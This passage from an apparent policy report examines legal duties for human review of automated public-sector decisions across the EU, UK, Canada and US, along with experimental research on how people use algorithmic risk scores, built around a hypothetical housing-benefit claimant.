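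A public body would also be harder to deter with fines. The GDPR lets each country decide whether its regulator can fine public authorities. The Netherlands allows it, and the Dutch regulator fined the tax authority €2.75 million in 2021 and €3.7 million in 2022 for other unlawful uses of personal data. The maximum fine for a company rises with its worldwide turnover. An agency has no turnover, so it can be fined at most €20 million for one of these breaches, less than a fortieth of what Uber has to pay if it loses. The money would come from taxpayers and go back to the government. The regulator's power to ban the processing is probably a more serious threat to an agency, which would immediately have to find another way to handle its caseload.

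The fine doesn't compensate the drivers either. A Swiss digital-rights group that helped them get their data is preparing a class action, six years after the first complaint, according to Sterling.

### What the AI Act will ask of reviewers

Article 22 covers decisions made without human involvement. The EU AI Act goes further for high-risk systems by regulating the work of the human involved. Its list of high-risk uses includes AI that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce or withdraw them. Pell's fraud score would probably be on the list, because the agency uses it to stop payments.

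The Act divides the duty between the "provider", which develops the system, and the "deployer", which uses it. An agency that builds its own model is both. The provider's part is in the European Commission's *Article 14*, from an online edition of the Act as it stood in July 2026. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, it must enable the overseer to:

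- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it misbehaves
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- stop the system

If Australia's aged-care tool counted as AI and were used in Europe, the fourth item would rule out its design, because assessors can't replace its results. But the article only requires the provider to make an override possible, so no one breaches it just because reviewers never use the override.

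The requirement for systems that identify people remotely, for example by matching faces in a crowd, is much more exact. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. An inspector could check this by counting signatures. But national or EU law can lift the requirement as disproportionate for policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a wrong match can do the most harm. A police force like the one in Detroit that arrested a man on a false match could be exempt.

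The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the deployer's duties. An agency must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". It must also monitor the system's performance, suspend the system if it appears to present a risk, keep the logs for at least six months, and inform people when it uses such a system to make or help make decisions about them. The duty to inform would cover Pell even if her caseworker had reviewed the file carefully, whereas Article 22 would not cover her in that case.

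The wording on staff overlaps with the conditions for effective oversight that Sterz and colleagues proposed. Authority corresponds to their condition of power, and competence and training correspond to understanding. But the article does not mention time, and it leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. An agency could give each caseworker a certificate, a reject button and a telephone helpline, and still assign her sixty files a day. A court might decide that "necessary support" includes enough time to read a file, but the text doesn't settle the question.

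The Act also leaves out many government systems. Software that only carries out rules written by people doesn't count as AI, so a scheme like Robodebt would fall outside the Act, though not outside Article 22. Under the preamble, tools made for the administrative work of tax and customs authorities are not high-risk law enforcement systems. The oversight rules may therefore not apply to the Dutch selection tools, which makes the argument over Article 22 more important.

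### The postponement

None of the duties in Articles 14 and 26 applies yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but in July *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) moved the date for the listed high-risk uses to 2 December 2027. According to its preamble, the reason was that delays in writing technical standards and setting up national authorities would have made compliance needlessly expensive.

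Systems that public authorities already use have longer to comply. If a system intended for public authorities is in service before December 2027 and nobody significantly changes its design, its provider and deployer have until 2 August 2030 to meet the high-risk rules. An agency that launches a newly designed fraud model in January 2028 must therefore comply from the first day, but if it launches the same model in November 2027 and leaves the design alone, it has more than two and a half years. According to the preamble, later copies of a model that was already on the market share this grace period. The grace period also gives an agency with an old system a reason not to redesign it, including in ways that would help its reviewers.

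The same regulation softened a duty, in force since February 2025, to ensure that staff who work with AI know enough about it. Organisations must now "take measures to support" that knowledge, but they need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Until the high-risk rules begin, this is the Act's main requirement about what someone like Pell's caseworker should understand.

Article 22 may also change. *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, a briefing by the law firm White & Case, explains that the July regulation was part of a wider package that the European Commission published on 19 November 2025. Another proposal in the package would rewrite Article 22 as a list of situations in which automated decisions are allowed. It would also clarify that a company can rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the decision. The route through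 national law, on which governments mainly depend, would remain. The July regulation left Article 22 unchanged because it does not affect the GDPR, apart from some special rules on using personal data to detect bias and test systems.

### The UK, Canada and the United States

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since replaced its version of Article 22. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose rules on this took effect in February 2026, defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. The EU has this test only in guidelines. But the Act drops Article 22's general prohibition. Except where sensitive data is involved, an organisation may let software make serious decisions alone, provided it informs the person and lets them comment, get a human to intervene, and contest the result.

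The consequences for Pell if a judge finds that her caseworker's click was meaningless depend on whether she lives in the EU or the UK. In the EU, the agency has broken the law unless a statute authorised the automation. In the UK, the decision may still be lawful, and Pell has a right to a human review afterwards. UK ministers, whose government runs the benefits system, can also make regulations, with Parliament's approval, about what counts as meaningful involvement. The UK's data protection regulator can impose heavy fines, but since 2022 it has generally preferred to reprimand public bodies.

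Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* involves a human earlier, but only at the top two of its four impact levels. Each department works out the level itself with a standard questionnaire, so a department that underestimates the harm may let the software decide alone. The government revised the directive in June 2025 and gave departments a year to adapt older systems. If a department broke the directive, Pell would still have to challenge the decision in court on ordinary grounds such as unfairness.

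The American rule is Memo M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued to federal agencies in April 2025. It applies to "high-impact" AI, roughly AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision with legal or similarly significant effects. Agencies must train the people who operate it and provide suitable human oversight. When appropriate, they must offer those affected a timely human review and a chance to appeal. Agencies had a year to comply or stop using the system, but an agency's own chief AI officer can waive a requirement if the agency reports this to the budget office. The memo doesn't bind the states, which run unemployment insurance and most courts that decide on bail. It is also easy to replace, as was the Biden administration memo it superseded, which was barely a year old.

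| Rule | When a human must be involved | Who can act on a breach |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Before the decision, unless a law, a contract or consent permits automation, and then on request | Data protection regulator, courts |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | While a high-risk system is in use, from December 2027 at the earliest | National market authorities, with fines on public bodies left to each country |
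| UK Act of 2025 | On request after the decision, with stricter rules for sensitive data | Data protection regulator, courts |
| Canadian directive | Before the decision, at the two higher impact levels | Treasury Board |
| US memo M-25-21 | During high-impact use, and on appeal when appropriate | The agency itself and the White House budget office |

Canada's directive would cover Pell's case without any argument over the word "solely". But the regulator that fined Uber could investigate a company against its will, and no outside body has that power under the Canadian or American rule.

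### Proving that the reviewer looked

These texts set out who owes a duty, to whom, and what the penalty is, but they don't show whether a caseworker reads the file. A regulator who wants to punish an agency for rubber-stamping has to prove that it happened.

*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines the difficulties with one duty, which is to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier believe this is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. The duty falls on the provider, who controls the interface and the instructions. But psychologists also trace the bias to workload, fatigue and whether reviewers have to answer for their decisions, which the agency controls. The provider may therefore do no more than add a warning to the manual. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that this shouldn't be enough, since Article 14 demands effective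 oversight, and that agencies should share the duty through Article 26. Their reading is plausible, but no court has yet had the chance to adopt it.

Even on that reading, one bad decision proves very little. Pell's caseworker may have trusted the score too much, or she may have read the payroll entries and honestly concluded that Pell had two jobs. An investigator needs many decisions to show a bias. The investigator could re-run the process as an experiment, but Laux and Ruschemeier expect that to be too slow and expensive for most legal proceedings.

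The investigator also has to know what the right answer was. Laux and Ruschemeier give the example of a hiring tool that picks three of ten women and four of ten men for interview. The women's rate is 75 per cent of the men's, which is below the 80 per cent fairness standard set by the tool's maker. The employer's overseer may still think the selection fair, and with so few candidates it isn't obvious that she is wrong. This problem is less serious in a case like Pell's, because whether she had a second job in April is a matter of fact, and her old employer can confirm the date she left.

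For now, Laux and Ruschemeier think the most practical evidence is an expert's opinion on reviewers' working conditions, including the time stamps on their decisions. If the log shows that Pell's caseworker confirmed sixty flags in ten minutes, an expert can easily explain to a judge that she can't have compared the payroll entries. If each file stayed open for seven minutes, the judge learns much less, because the caseworker may have been reading the file or talking on the phone about another one.

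## What laws and courts require by way of records, reasons and appeal

Time stamps may help an investigator, but before Pell can contest the decision, she has to find out that software scored her and what the score was based on. Officials and lawyers use "transparency" to cover all of these separate duties, but an agency can fulfil one completely and neglect the others.

### Four duties with one name

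| Duty | What Pell's agency would produce | Who can use it | What for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the person that a system was used | A line in her letter: "We used an automated risk score in this review" | Pell | Knowing there is something to ask about |
| Explain the individual decision | "Payroll data showed two employers in April" | Pell, her adviser, a tribunal | Contesting the decision |
| Publish how the system works | A description of the model's data, tests and threshold, or the code itself | Journalists, researchers, tenants' groups | Finding faults that affect many people |
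| Keep logs | The score, model version and caseworker's actions, with times | Regulators, auditors, courts | Reconstructing what happened |

These documents are poor substitutes for one another. A journalist who reads the published description learns that the model uses payroll data, but not that Pell's April entry is misleading. Pell can use the explanation to answer with a payslip, but she can't learn from it that forty other tenants had the same problem. The logs might show the pattern, but a claimant can't usually demand an agency's logs about other people.

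### How much explanation a person can demand

The leading European ruling on explanations is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). The case began when a phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman identified as CK because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had automatically assessed her as a bad risk. The agency told CK that it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting". According to a court in Vienna, the information she received suggested that her credit was good. The agency claimed that any further information was a trade secret.

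The GDPR entitles people subject to automated decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved". An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought this should include the personal data, the mathematical formula, and the value CK received for each factor. The expert also wanted the agency to list the scores it produced with the same formula in the six months before and after CK's, so that CK could check what the agency told her.

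The CJEU put more weight on whether CK could understand the answer. It held that she has a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles the agency actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step satisfies that right. The CJEU suggested that telling a person how far a change in her data would have changed the result might be enough.

For Pell, that could be a single sentence: if the payroll data had shown one employer in April, she would have scored 41 instead of 87. She would then know to send proof of her leaving date. But many changes might bring a score below 80, and the agency chooses which one to mention. It might truthfully tell Pell that she would have passed if she were ten years older, which would give her nothing to correct, though it might be relevant to a discrimination claim.

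A company that pleads a trade secret, as Dun & Bradstreet did, must now hand the disputed information to the regulator or the court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. The CJEU held that the GDPR doesn't allow a blanket rule like Austria's, which generally denied access when it would endanger a business secret. A judge may therefore end up checking the formula on the person's behalf, which is a reasonable compromise if the judge has an expert to help.

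The ruling concerns decisions that count as automated under Article 22, so Pell's agency could still argue that its caseworker made the decision. Enforcement may also be slow. An Austrian court ruled in CK's favour in October 2019, and that decision became final. The City of Vienna, which was supposed to enforce it, refused because it thought the credit agency had explained enough, although the credit agency had told CK nothing new since the 2019 decision. More than five years after that decision, CK was still in court over the explanation.

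### When outsiders need the code

Explaining a decision to one person can't show whether a program applies the law correctly to everybody. This was the problem with BOSCO, the Spanish government's software for deciding who gets a discount on electricity bills. According to the Free Software Foundation Europe (FSFE, 2026), Spain created the discount in 2009 for an estimated five million households. They all had to register again by the end of 2018 so that BOSCO could reassess them under stricter rules.

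An electricity company enters the applicant's details, and BOSCO returns a green or red flag that the company has to follow. If the flag is red because the applicant failed the conditions, it comes without reasons. The applicant can complain to a consumer office but has to guess what went wrong.

Civio (2025), a Spanish foundation that monitors public institutions, first asked for BOSCO's source code in 2018. It told the courts that the software had wrongly rejected widows and had asked large families for consent that the rules didn't require. Spain's transparency council granted Civio the technical specification and test results but not the code, and two courts upheld the refusal.

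The Tribunal Supremo, Spain's Supreme Court, overturned it in September 2025 (*Sentencia núm. 1119/2025*, 2025). The government argued that it owned the copyright. The court agreed, but reasoned that copyright exists mainly to reward creators and protect their investment, and that this purpose matters much less when a government writes a program to carry out its own public duties. If the government feared that others would copy the code, it could make Civio promise to keep it confidential.

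The government also argued that releasing the code would help hackers reach sensitive data, such as records of disability or domestic violence. Its experts had said that disclosure makes the weaknesses of any program more serious. The court accepted this as fact, but pointed out that if it were reason enough to withhold code, nobody could ever see the code of a public program. Outside scrutiny can also reveal weaknesses early, and Spain had published the code of its COVID contact-tracing app.

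The court then held that a general description of how BOSCO works was not enough, because only the code would show exactly whether its instructions matched the legal conditions. An error in an automated system recurs in every similar case, and Spain had no independent authority to check such programs.

The court held only that transparency may sometimes require disclosing the code, so the judgment doesn't open every government program to inspection. A promise of confidentiality could also make it hard for Civio to show the public what it finds. At the end of 2025, more than three months after the judgment, Civio still did not have the code.

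The ruling would also help less with Pell's fraud score. BOSCO applies rules that people wrote, so a programmer can compare its code with the regulations line by line. A learned model's code may show little more than how to combine a long list of numbers. To find out whether late final wages raise everybody's score, an outsider would need the trained model and a set of realistic files to run through it.

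### French and Dutch limits on the system itself

CK and Civio sought information about how systems already in use worked, whereas French law bars an agency from letting a system decide alone if the agency can't explain it. The Constitutional Council set out the conditions in decision 2018-765 DC of June 2018. The agency must be able to explain to the person, in detail and in intelligible form, how the software handled their case. If it can't disclose the software's principles without revealing a protected secret, it can't use the software as the sole basis for an individual decision. Nor can it rely solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the agency's control and approval.

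This last condition is narrower than a ban on self-learning systems, though people sometimes describe it that way. A model that learned from past cases doesn't revise its own rules if it stays fixed until officials have tested and approved an update, so Pell's model might pass. It would fail the duty to explain if nobody at the agency could work out how it arrived at 87. But the conditions apply only when software is the sole basis for the decision, so her caseworker's click could put the decision outside them, as it could under Article 22.

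French administrative law imposes a further duty that applies whether or not the decision was solely automated. When an algorithm contributed to an individual decision, the person can ask how much it contributed, what data it used and where the data came from, and which parameters and weights it applied to her. Larger public bodies must also publish the rules of the main algorithms behind such decisions. Pell would probably learn more from such a request than from the CJEU's ruling, if the agency answered it.

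A Dutch court stopped SyRI altogether because outsiders couldn't check it. The system linked personal data from many public bodies to flag people as a higher risk for benefit or tax fraud. A flag could lead to an investigation, but it didn't stop a payment by itself. The government kept the risk model secret because it feared people would adapt their behaviour to avoid detection. It didn't notify the people it flagged, and it gave the court no way to verify its account of how SyRI worked.

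On 5 February 2020 the District Court of The Hague held that the legislation behind SyRI violated the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim but found that the legislation had too few safeguards for such an intrusive and unverifiable system. It ruled that the legislation had no binding effect, and it left open whether a flag was an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR. The government did not appeal. Because this was a first-instance judgment on an unusually broad scheme, a government could still defend a narrower tool.

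The worry about people gaming the system is a fair reason not to publish the threshold of 80, but a poor one for hiding the two employers from Pell once the system has flagged her. Naming them would let her clear up the mistake if she is honest. It would be little help in cheating, because she would have trouble inventing a leaving date that her old employer would confirm.

### What the AI Act adds

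The EU AI Act contains a version of each of the four duties, but at the end of 2026 Pell could make very little use of them.

Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically, so that people can later trace what it did. For systems that identify people remotely, the article lists what the logs must contain at a minimum, including the time of each use and the people who verified the result. It sets no such minimum for benefit systems. Pell's agency might log the score of 87 without the payroll entries behind it and argue that it had complied.

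Article 27 requires a public body to assess a high-risk system's impact on fundamental rights before first using it. The agency must describe whom the system will affect, how it could harm them, how staff will oversee it, and what the agency will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. It sends the results to the national market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council allowed agencies to reuse parts of their data protection assessments here, and told the European Commission's AI Office to write a template questionnaire. These changes avoid duplicate work, but they also make it easier to complete the assessment without thinking about someone like Pell.

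Article 49 creates an EU database in which providers register high-risk systems and public bodies register their use of them. The public can't see the entries on policing, migration and border control. If a provider thinks a system with a listed use is exempt because it poses no significant risk, it must still register the system. Since the July changes, the provider no longer has to include a summary of its reasons, so outsiders can see that it claimed an exemption but not why. Regulators can still ask for the reasons.

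Article 85 lets anyone who suspects a breach of the Act complain to the market surveillance authority. The authority must take the complaint into account, but unlike the GDPR, the article doesn't entitle the complainant to an answer. Equality bodies and other public authorities that protect fundamental rights have a stronger position because they can get a system's documents through the market surveillance authority. That authority must request the documents from the agency if necessary.

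The most useful provision for Pell is *Article 86* of the EU AI Act, which entitles a person to "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and of the main elements of the decision. This right applies whether or not a caseworker made the final decision, as long as the decision was based on the output of a high-risk system and seriously affects her in a way she considers harmful.

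The July changes postponed some of these duties explicitly and left others in an odd position:

| Article | Duty | Date for benefit systems |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Automatic logs | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |
| 27 | Fundamental rights assessment | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |
| 49 | Registration | 2 August 2026 on paper, but in doubt |
| 85 | Complaints | Applies since 2 August 2026 |
| 86 | Explanation | 2 August 2026 on paper, but in doubt |

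The doubt comes from how lawmakers drafted the delay. The amended Article 113 of the EU AI Act keeps 2 August 2026 as the general starting date and postpones only three sections of the chapter on high-risk systems. Articles 49 and 86 are outside those sections, so Pell's lawyer could argue that she can demand an explanation today. But one of the postponed sections contains the rules on which systems count as high-risk. The agency could answer that no benefit system has that status until December 2027, so there is nothing to register or explain.

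The agency seems to have the better argument. The grace period for older systems gives public authorities until August 2030 and covers the Act as a whole. Requiring an explanation before any of the other high-risk duties apply would fit awkwardly with that. But no court has settled the question, and the lawmakers could easily have postponed the two articles by name.

People can use Article 85 now, but only to complain about breaches of duties that already apply. The law firm Reed Smith lists these as the prohibited practices, the rules for general-purpose models, some transparency rules such as labelling, and the duty concerning staff knowledge of AI. Pell could complain that the agency had done nothing to train her caseworker, but she would have to wait until the logging duty applies to complain about missing logs.

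### American due process

American courts start from the procedure a government owes people before it takes something from them. The Constitution forbids the government to deprive anyone of property without due process of law, and a benefit counts as property if the law entitles the person to it.

In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), New York City had stopped welfare payments to people it considered ineligible and offered a full hearing only afterwards. The Supreme Court held that the hearing must come first, because someone who depends on welfare may have nothing to live on while she waits. The recipient must receive timely notice with detailed reasons, and be able to speak, present evidence and question the witnesses against her. The decision-maker must be impartial, explain the decision, and rely only on the law and the evidence from the hearing. The recipient may bring a lawyer, but the state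 doesn't have to provide one.

The Court was less demanding six years later in *Mathews v. Eldridge*. George Eldridge lost his disability benefits after officials reviewed his medical condition, largely on paper. The Court held that a full hearing afterwards was enough, and said that judges should weigh three factors:

- how important the interest at stake is to the person
- how likely the existing procedure is to produce a mistake, and how much an extra safeguard would help
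- the government's interest, including the cost of that safeguard

Disability benefits didn't depend on financial need, and the Court considered medical reports fairly reliable evidence. Justice Brennan pointed out in dissent that the Eldridge family lost their home to foreclosure after the payments stopped.

Pell's housing benefit does depend on need, so her interest is close to that of the claimants in *Goldberg*. To illustrate the other factors, suppose her agency flags 1,000 claims a month and 950 of the flags are right. Each month, 50 people lose their rent money by mistake. If the agency kept paying everyone for two weeks while it held hearings, at $450 each, it would spend $427,500 on people who weren't entitled to it and might recover little. But a phone call about the discrepancy would take a few minutes and clear up most mistakes like Pell's. Even a judge worried about the cost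 of full hearings could reasonably require the call.

Under *Mathews*, judges consider the risk of error in cases generally, not in exceptional ones. The agency would therefore cite the model's 95 per cent accuracy. In reply, Pell's lawyer would need records showing that the model is much less accurate for people who have just changed jobs, so Pell's right to a hearing may depend on whether anyone kept those records.

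In 2017, a federal court in Texas allowed Houston teachers to take a due process claim to trial because they had no meaningful way to check the scores their school district used in dismissal decisions. A private company produced the scores with a formula it would not reveal. The court reasoned that the company could keep its formula secret, but that the district might then have to stop using the scores. The case settled before any final judgment on this reasoning. Like the French rule, the court's reasoning puts pressure on the public body, which can refuse to buy software that it isn't allowed to explain.

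### What a working appeal needs

Neither continent has a single law that gives Pell everything she needs for an effective appeal. She would need:

- Notice before the payment stops, with enough time to reply. *Goldberg* requires this for welfare. A letter that arrives after the missed rent payment is too late.
- Reasons that she can answer. "A review of your circumstances" is not one, but "two employers in April" is.
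- An independent decider. In Europe, the right to a fair trial in Article 6 of the human rights convention generally covers disputes over welfare benefits, so an internal review by the caseworker's manager can't be the last stage.
- Power to change the result. If the decider can only send the file back, the same caseworker may see the same score under the same red banner.
- Payment while she waits. Under American rules for Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes, a recipient who asks for a hearing before a cut takes effect can generally keep her benefits until the decision. The state may recover the cost if she loses, which probably deters some people with good cases.
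- A way to correct everyone hit by the same fault.

The law is weakest on the last of these. If Pell wins, the agency owes her the arrears, but the tribunal normally has no power over the files of the other forty tenants, who may not know anything went wrong. Some laws even limit what others can gain from a successful case. Under Britain's "anti-test-case rule", when a higher tribunal or court finds that the benefits department misread the law, other claimants generally can't use the ruling to claim money for the period before it.

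American class actions can cover a whole group, and a ruling like the one on SyRI removes the system for everyone. Otherwise, the agency has to search its logs for similar cases and reopen them. Some models also make corrections technically awkward. Houston's school district told its teachers that it could not correct one score without rerunning the analysis for the whole district, which might change everyone else's score.

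### Sanctions against a public body

Under both the GDPR and the AI Act, a private company that ignores these duties risks a large fine, but each EU country decides whether its public bodies can be fined. Germany exempts its public authorities from data protection fines, and Ireland generally caps them at €1 million. Spain's data protection authority concluded in 2024 that BOSCO makes automated decisions under Article 22, but the authority can only declare that a ministry broke the law, not fine it. In the Netherlands, Pell's agency could be fined millions for a breach that would bring no fine in Germany.

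EU lawmakers made this choice themselves for the EU's own institutions. Under the AI Act, the EDPS can fine those institutions up to €1.5 million for using a prohibited system and up to €750,000 for other breaches.

Even for private companies, the Act's list of duties that carry a maximum fine omits the fundamental rights assessment and the right to an explanation. Countries must still provide effective penalties for those breaches, but the penalties may be warnings or other non-monetary measures.

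Apart from fines, a regulator can order an agency to stop using the data, and a claimant can seek compensation in court. In France, a court may void a decision that doesn't disclose the algorithm. This is arguably a better incentive than a fine, because the agency has to redo the work and the claimant benefits. But all of these remedies depend on the agency obeying the order. Months after the Spanish government lost in the country's highest ordinary court, Civio was still waiting for it to comply.

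### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, has written a treaty that would extend some of these duties beyond the EU. The treaty, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, covers AI used by public authorities and by companies acting for them. Countries that join must ensure that people can get enough information to contest decisions made or substantially informed by AI when these decisions significantly affect their human rights. They must also let people complain to a competent authority.

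The convention opened for signature in September 2024, and the EU, the United Kingdom and the United States were among the first to sign. A signature alone doesn't bind a country to carry it out. The convention takes effect only after five signatories, including at least three members of the Council of Europe, have ratified it, and it had not taken effect by the end of 2025.

The convention binds countries that ratify it, but its terms are loosely worded, and each country decides how to carry them out. A conference of the member countries reviews progress, but the convention creates no new court to hear complaints and provides for no fines. If Pell's country ratified it, she could cite it when arguing how national law should be read, but she would still need a national law that gave her a right to appeal.

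## Experiments on people who check algorithmic advice

A log may show that Pell's file was open for seven minutes, but it takes experiments to show whether seven minutes is enough to catch a wrong flag, or whether the red banner discouraged the caseworker from looking. Researchers give people cases with known answers, randomly choose who sees the algorithm's advice, and compare the groups. If the groups differ by more than chance would explain, the advice caused the difference.

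### Telling a good score from a bad one

Green's doubts about oversight draw partly on experiments he ran with Yiling Chen. Green and Chen (2019), in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, recruited 1,156 people online to assess criminal defendants and 732 to assess loan applicants. Each participant read 40 short profiles and estimated the chance that the defendant would miss court or be rearrested, or that the borrower would default. The profiles came from real past cases with known outcomes, and participants earned more for better estimates.

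Each estimate scored one minus the square of its distance from the outcome, which was 1 if the bad event happened and 0 if it didn't. Someone who always answers "50 per cent" scores 0.75.

| What participants had | Bail | Loans |
|---|---|---|
| The profile only | 0.750 | 0.757 |
| The profile and the algorithm's score | 0.774 | 0.802 |
| The score, already filled in as their answer | No reliable difference from the row above | Same |
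| The score and the factors that raised or lowered it | No reliable difference from seeing the score | Same |
| The score, then the true outcome after each case | 0.751 | 0.779 |
| Their own estimate first, then the score and a second estimate | 0.782 | 0.813 |
| The algorithm alone | 0.803 | 0.823 |

Without the algorithm's score, people judging defendants did no better than if they had answered "50 per cent" every time. Seeing the score usually improved their estimates, but they still did worse than the algorithm alone.

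An official who can reject a score also has to know when to reject it, and participants generally did this poorly. Of the ten groups that saw the score, five in each setting, only the loan group that also saw explanations relied on it more when it was more accurate. Three of the bail groups relied on it less when it was more accurate. Confident participants were no more accurate than hesitant ones.

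The defendant's race affected how people used the score. When the score was higher than people's unaided estimates, participants who saw only the number moved halfway towards it for Black defendants, but about an eighth of the way for white defendants.

### Estimating a risk and deciding what to do about it

A caseworker has to estimate whether a claim is fraudulent and decide whether the suspicion justifies stopping somebody's rent support. Green and Chen (2021) studied these two tasks separately in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*. Some of their 2,140 lay participants only estimated risks, and others only made decisions. They randomly chose which participants in each group saw a risk score.

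In one setting, participants decided on applications for government home improvement loans. Seeing the score lowered their average estimate of an applicant's risk from 38.5 to 24.3 per cent and made the estimates more accurate. They still rejected about as many applications, 23 per cent against 22 without the score, because seeing it made them warier of any given risk. For an applicant whose estimated risk was 30 per cent, the chance of rejection rose from 8.7 per cent without a score to 18.8 per cent with one. In Green and Chen's simulations, this extra caution reduced aid by 8.3 per cent compared with a score that only improved the estimates.

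In the bail setting, participants who saw a score became more lenient with defendants who seemed low-risk and harsher with those who seemed high-risk. Green and Chen calculate that this shift widened the racial gap in detention by 1.9 per cent.

They had to infer the deciders' beliefs from the other group's estimates, because asking the deciders about risk would have made them think about it. The inference seems reasonable, and the result is worrying for Pell. Seeing a score of 87 under a red banner may lead her caseworker to treat fraud as the only question and give the rent less weight than she otherwise would.

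Professionals may also be susceptible to this, though perhaps less than laypeople. Green and Chen cite an earlier experiment in which 340 judges passed simulated sentences. Seeing a risk score made the judges more likely to imprison a poor defendant and less likely to imprison a well-off one.

### Advice that fits a prejudice

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, tested whether people follow an algorithm more readily than a human expert who gives the same advice, as we would expect if people simply trust machines too much. They ran three experiments with between 605 and 1,345 participants each.

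In the first experiment, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc asked participants to judge a teacher's performance. They showed participants a prediction that contradicted the other evidence and attributed it to either an algorithm or a human expert. Participants did not defer to the algorithm more than to the expert. The second experiment produced the same result and also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, with no significant difference between human and algorithmic predictions.

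The third experiment tested 1,345 civil servants shortly after the Dutch child benefits scandal. They didn't defer to the algorithm either, and this time the stereotype had no detectable effect. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but they had no comparable group of officials from before the scandal. Officials may always have differed from the public on this, or may have taken care to look fair in a survey. The comparison with a human expert also can't rule out that participants trusted both sources too much.

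Researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre went further and gave professionals a tool that did discriminate. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports their experiment with 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each chose one applicant for a job or a loan from each of 12 pairs. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed arithmetic or decided how much of a loan to repay, and the professionals earned more if they picked well.

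One group of participants decided alone. A second had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third had advice from a "generic" AI that strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told participants that relying on the generic AI might lead them to discriminate, but those who had its advice followed it just as often as others followed the fair AI's.

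Participants didn't follow either tool closely. Even when the AI's advice clearly favoured one applicant, they chose that person only about 55 per cent of the time. But this was enough to change whom they picked. Professionals deciding without AI favoured women. This preference disappeared with the fair AI and became a preference for men with the generic AI.

Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that their participants showed more algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, than automation bias. Most would have earned more by following the AI's advice every time. This comparison probably favours the AI, because the researchers trained it on the same 528 applicants it then graded. The generic tool was also more accurate in their checks, at about 91 per cent compared with 85 per cent for the other tool, so participants who followed it may have done so deliberately to earn the bonus.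 In later interviews, professionals said they would put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness.

### A risk score in a working court

In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers tested a risk-scoring tool, the Public Safety Assessment, in real court hearings. At a first hearing after an arrest, the judge either releases the person on a promise to return or requires a cash deposit. The tool uses age and criminal history to predict whether the person will miss court or commit a new crime, and a formula turns the predictions into a recommendation. The judge saw the tool's output only in randomly selected hearings. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner, Imai and colleagues, 2024) analysed 1,891 cases from the trial's interim data.

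When a judge in such a trial demands cash bail, nobody learns whether the person would have behaved well after an unconditional release. But because cases are assigned at random, the two groups should contain about the same share of people who would have behaved well. If the judge unconditionally releases more of these people in one group, that group must contain fewer unnecessary demands for cash. Researchers can therefore compare mistakes in the two groups without knowing which demands were mistaken.

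The judge's decisions matched the recommendation in about 70 per cent of cases when the judge had not seen it and 75.5 per cent when the judge had. Seeing it did not significantly change how often the judge was wrong. The judge required cash in about a quarter of cases either way, so the advice seems to have mainly changed who had to pay, rather than how many people did.

The tool was harsher than the judge and recommended cash bail in about 36 per cent of cases. Ben-Michael and colleagues estimate that following it automatically would have led to more unnecessary cash bail. They also gave the same short list of facts to Llama 3, a language model from 2024. It too was harsher and less accurate than the judge, but models have improved so much since then that the Llama 3 result is mainly of historical interest.

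Whether the judge or the tool does better depends partly on how much weight each kind of mistake is given. For missed court dates, the judge clearly does better only if an unnecessary demand for cash counts as at least 1.63 times as bad as a release that goes wrong. For violent crime, the judge does better even if the unnecessary demand counts as only about a third as bad. The tool's harshness is also partly a choice, because its formula reflects how much misconduct a county will tolerate, and a county could make it more lenient.

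The trial is better evidence about officials than any online experiment, but it covers only one county's court, and the researchers present the interim results to illustrate their method. It doesn't support a general rule that people should defer to algorithms.

### When overruling makes an accurate system worse

There is a case for removing Pell's caseworker. If people can't tell good advice from bad, they do more harm by overriding a more accurate system.

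Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, tested this idea across 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. They expressed differences in performance in standard deviations, where 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 medium. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64, but worse by 0.23 than either the people or the AI alone, whichever did better.

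The average hides a split. When the AI was better alone, adding a person cost 0.54 compared with leaving the AI to it. When the person was better alone, the combination beat both, by 0.46. One of the experiments shows this neatly, because it used the same interface, the same pool of participants and equally accurate AI for different tasks:

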